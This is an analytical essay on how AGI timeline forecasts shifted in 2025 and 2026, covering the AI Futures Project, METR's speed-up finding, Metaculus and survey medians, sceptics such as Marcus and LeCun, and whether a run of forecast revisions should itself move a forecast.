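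Patel (2026) still claims that models lack basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he points out that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't be his video editor. He now thinks that AI can get good at AI research without those abilities, and that automated researchers would then make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He no longer assumes that people would have to supply the missing abilities at their own pace. His new date is therefore no more reliable than his claim that AI research resembles mathematics.

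Other reversals are less complete than they sound. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, contrasts two statements by Andrej Karpathy. In October 2025 Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought that good ones would take a decade. In December, after trying new coding agents, he described them as a "powerful alien tool" and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He had changed his mind about programming tools, but he did not give a new date for AGI. François Chollet did, saying in August 2025 that his estimate had dropped from about ten years to about five because reasoning models had begun to adapt to problems they had not seen.

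Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, shortened his timeline by about a year over the first half of 2026, partly because he had been wrong about one argument for a longer timeline. In January he had argued that much recent progress came from letting models think for longer, which would soon make them too expensive. He later saw an analysis by Redwood Research, which found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of the human cost. He still thinks there is a real chance of waiting until the mid-2030s.

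### The AI Futures Project's return to 2027

The *AI 2027* group has both lengthened and shortened its timelines. In its April 2025 scenario, AI automates AI research in 2027, but the group expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than the scenario depicted, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026).

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model, which predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the difference to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that Kokotajlo's own forecast was "around 2030" and that the model predicted superintelligence in 2034.

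The forecast dates then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also admitted that METR's time horizons were a weak basis for a date, since it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

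The large change came on 10 November, five days after METR's report, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. They use the term for AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers. Lifland's earlier median for its arrival was about 2030. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

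METR had measured the quantity that the group had lowered in December. Lifland and colleagues infer from the report that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

A surprise like that can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to report such a figure if the speed-up was real than if it wasn't. Someone who fully trusted the old model would then raise their probability that the speed-up was real from 4% to about 29%, and would still think the figure was probably too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that their model was wrong, which is reasonable for a new model, but they could not find the error.

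They support the new date with several extrapolations, most of which fall between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the inputs come from one company, including its benchmark scores, its staff's estimates of their own productivity and its figures on how much research it has automated. Later in November, OpenAI published data showing only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mother Jones also found that even the people most worried about AI takeover usually think extreme risks are a few years away.

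### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Larger groups give later dates. The table shows how some of the main forecasts have moved.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median, with the date of each statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (2016); about 2060 (2022); 2047 (2023); 2042 (latest) |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2031 (start of 2025); November 2033 (January 2026); October 2032 (July 2026) |
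| Erdil | Full automation of remote work; in 2026, "full automation" | About 2063 (2023); about 2045 (April 2025); 2040 (November 2026) |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 (before METR's report); 2027 (November 2026) |

On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from thousands of people, the predicted date moved more than two years later during 2025. Wiblin explains that reasoning models had turned out to be much better at mathematics and code but not at booking a flight or organising an event. The date also depends on the question's wording, which requires a single system to pass a long Turing test and several written benchmarks, and to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. AI could therefore automate most office work and still not meet these criteria because no robot was good enough.

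The AI Impacts question covers every task, including physical work. The LEAP panel's definition leaves physical work out, yet its median of 2050 is eight years later than the AI Impacts median. The difference in definitions can't explain this gap, because the easier milestone has the later date. The respondents also differ, since AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, while LEAP draws on a wider range of experts.

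The LEAP date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes it earlier than a forecast without that condition. If the panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, the chance of it arriving by 2050 would be only 40%, and the median without the condition would be later than 2050. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so a pause in 2027 would make them too early.

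### People who have kept their view

Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Arvind Narayanan have not changed their views much, but they defend different claims. LeCun still objects to the design of language models, and his range of dates for a better design is so wide that few results in the meantime could contradict him.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades, thinks they remain unreliable because they lack explicit reasoning and a stable model of the world. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 appeared, he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. The Independent reports that he called the *AI 2027* story "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". In September 2026, he disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

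Narayanan has the best reason to leave his forecast unchanged, because it is about how long firms and institutions take to adapt, and rising scores are weak evidence about that. He is candid in AI as Normal Technology that recursive self-improvement would be an exception, but that is the event people with short timelines expect. If METR's finding is an early sign of it, his framework does not predict what comes next.

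### Moving the goalposts

Critics often accuse sceptics of redefining intelligence as whatever machines still can't do. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* supports this charge by arguing that a century ago people would have counted fast calculation and a huge memory as signs of intelligence. Once computers had both, the word came to mean language, logic and pattern recognition. Now that models can do those too, tests of AGI measure what models still can't do.

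Patel (2025) defends some of this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, though he admits that the charge is often fair. He says that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, and most of the jobs were still there, even though researchers had solved the problems that he thought stood in the way, such as general understanding and reasoning. He concludes that there is more to intelligence and work than he had realised.

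That is a good defence as long as the goal doesn't change. Patel's goal was the automation of nearly all knowledge work, and he changed only his opinion of what it would take. Someone who says AI will never prove an important theorem, and then says proving theorems was never the point, has changed the goal. Toby Ord's response to the mathematical results of 2026 falls between these two cases. Patel quotes him as finding very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. That is true and important for mathematics, but Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities.

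However, this defence can also weaken the sceptics' case, because people who have so often misjudged which abilities are enough may also be misjudging which ones are necessary. In 2025 many said that agents would be of little use until models could learn on the job. By the end of the year programmers were handing agents whole projects, even though Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning or any of the other supposed obstacles. Patel's point therefore supports wider uncertainty in both directions, rather than a later date in particular.

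Optimists also change their criteria after making a forecast, as Amodei did when he narrowed his forecast about code to his own company. One remedy is to fix the criteria in advance. In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing a Pulitzer-calibre book. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI meets that standard, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it doesn't.

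### Whether a run of revisions should shift a forecast

If a forecaster can predict which way her opinion will move, she should move it now. Suppose she gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 but expects next year's evidence to persuade her that the chance is 40%. She should then raise her estimate to 40% today. Her current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, so she should expect upward and downward revisions to balance out.

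thezvi uses much the same reasoning against people who changed their minds in November. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, so he asks what anyone expected METR to find inside Anthropic. He regards many of the revisions as corrections of an earlier failure to update. He also thinks some people have now gone too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

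Erdil and the AI Impacts respondents have moved their forecasts earlier with every revision, even though the passage of time alone pushes a median later. Three revisions in the same direction are only modest evidence that they were reacting too slowly, since three fair coin tosses all come up the same a quarter of the time. Revisions by many people also don't count as separate observations when everyone is responding to the same model or report. The Metaculus and AI Futures Project forecasts both moved later before they moved earlier, and extrapolating from the revisions of late 2025 would have predicted the wrong direction.

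Extrapolating from revisions also leads to conclusions that are too strong. Erdil's median was 20 years away in April 2025 and about 13 years away in November 2026. If the gap kept closing at that rate, it would reach zero around 2030, which is Patel's date. Two numbers are too little evidence for that conclusion. A forecaster whose dates have moved earlier several times seems justified in making a milder correction, moving her median a few years earlier and giving more weight to early arrival.

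Events will eventually test the forecasts better than revisions do. In their November debate, Erdil gave a chance of about 20%, and Kokotajlo one above 50%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The outcome will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1 if this happens, and Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't. The latter would not be enough to settle whether full automation is due in the early 2030s or in 2040.
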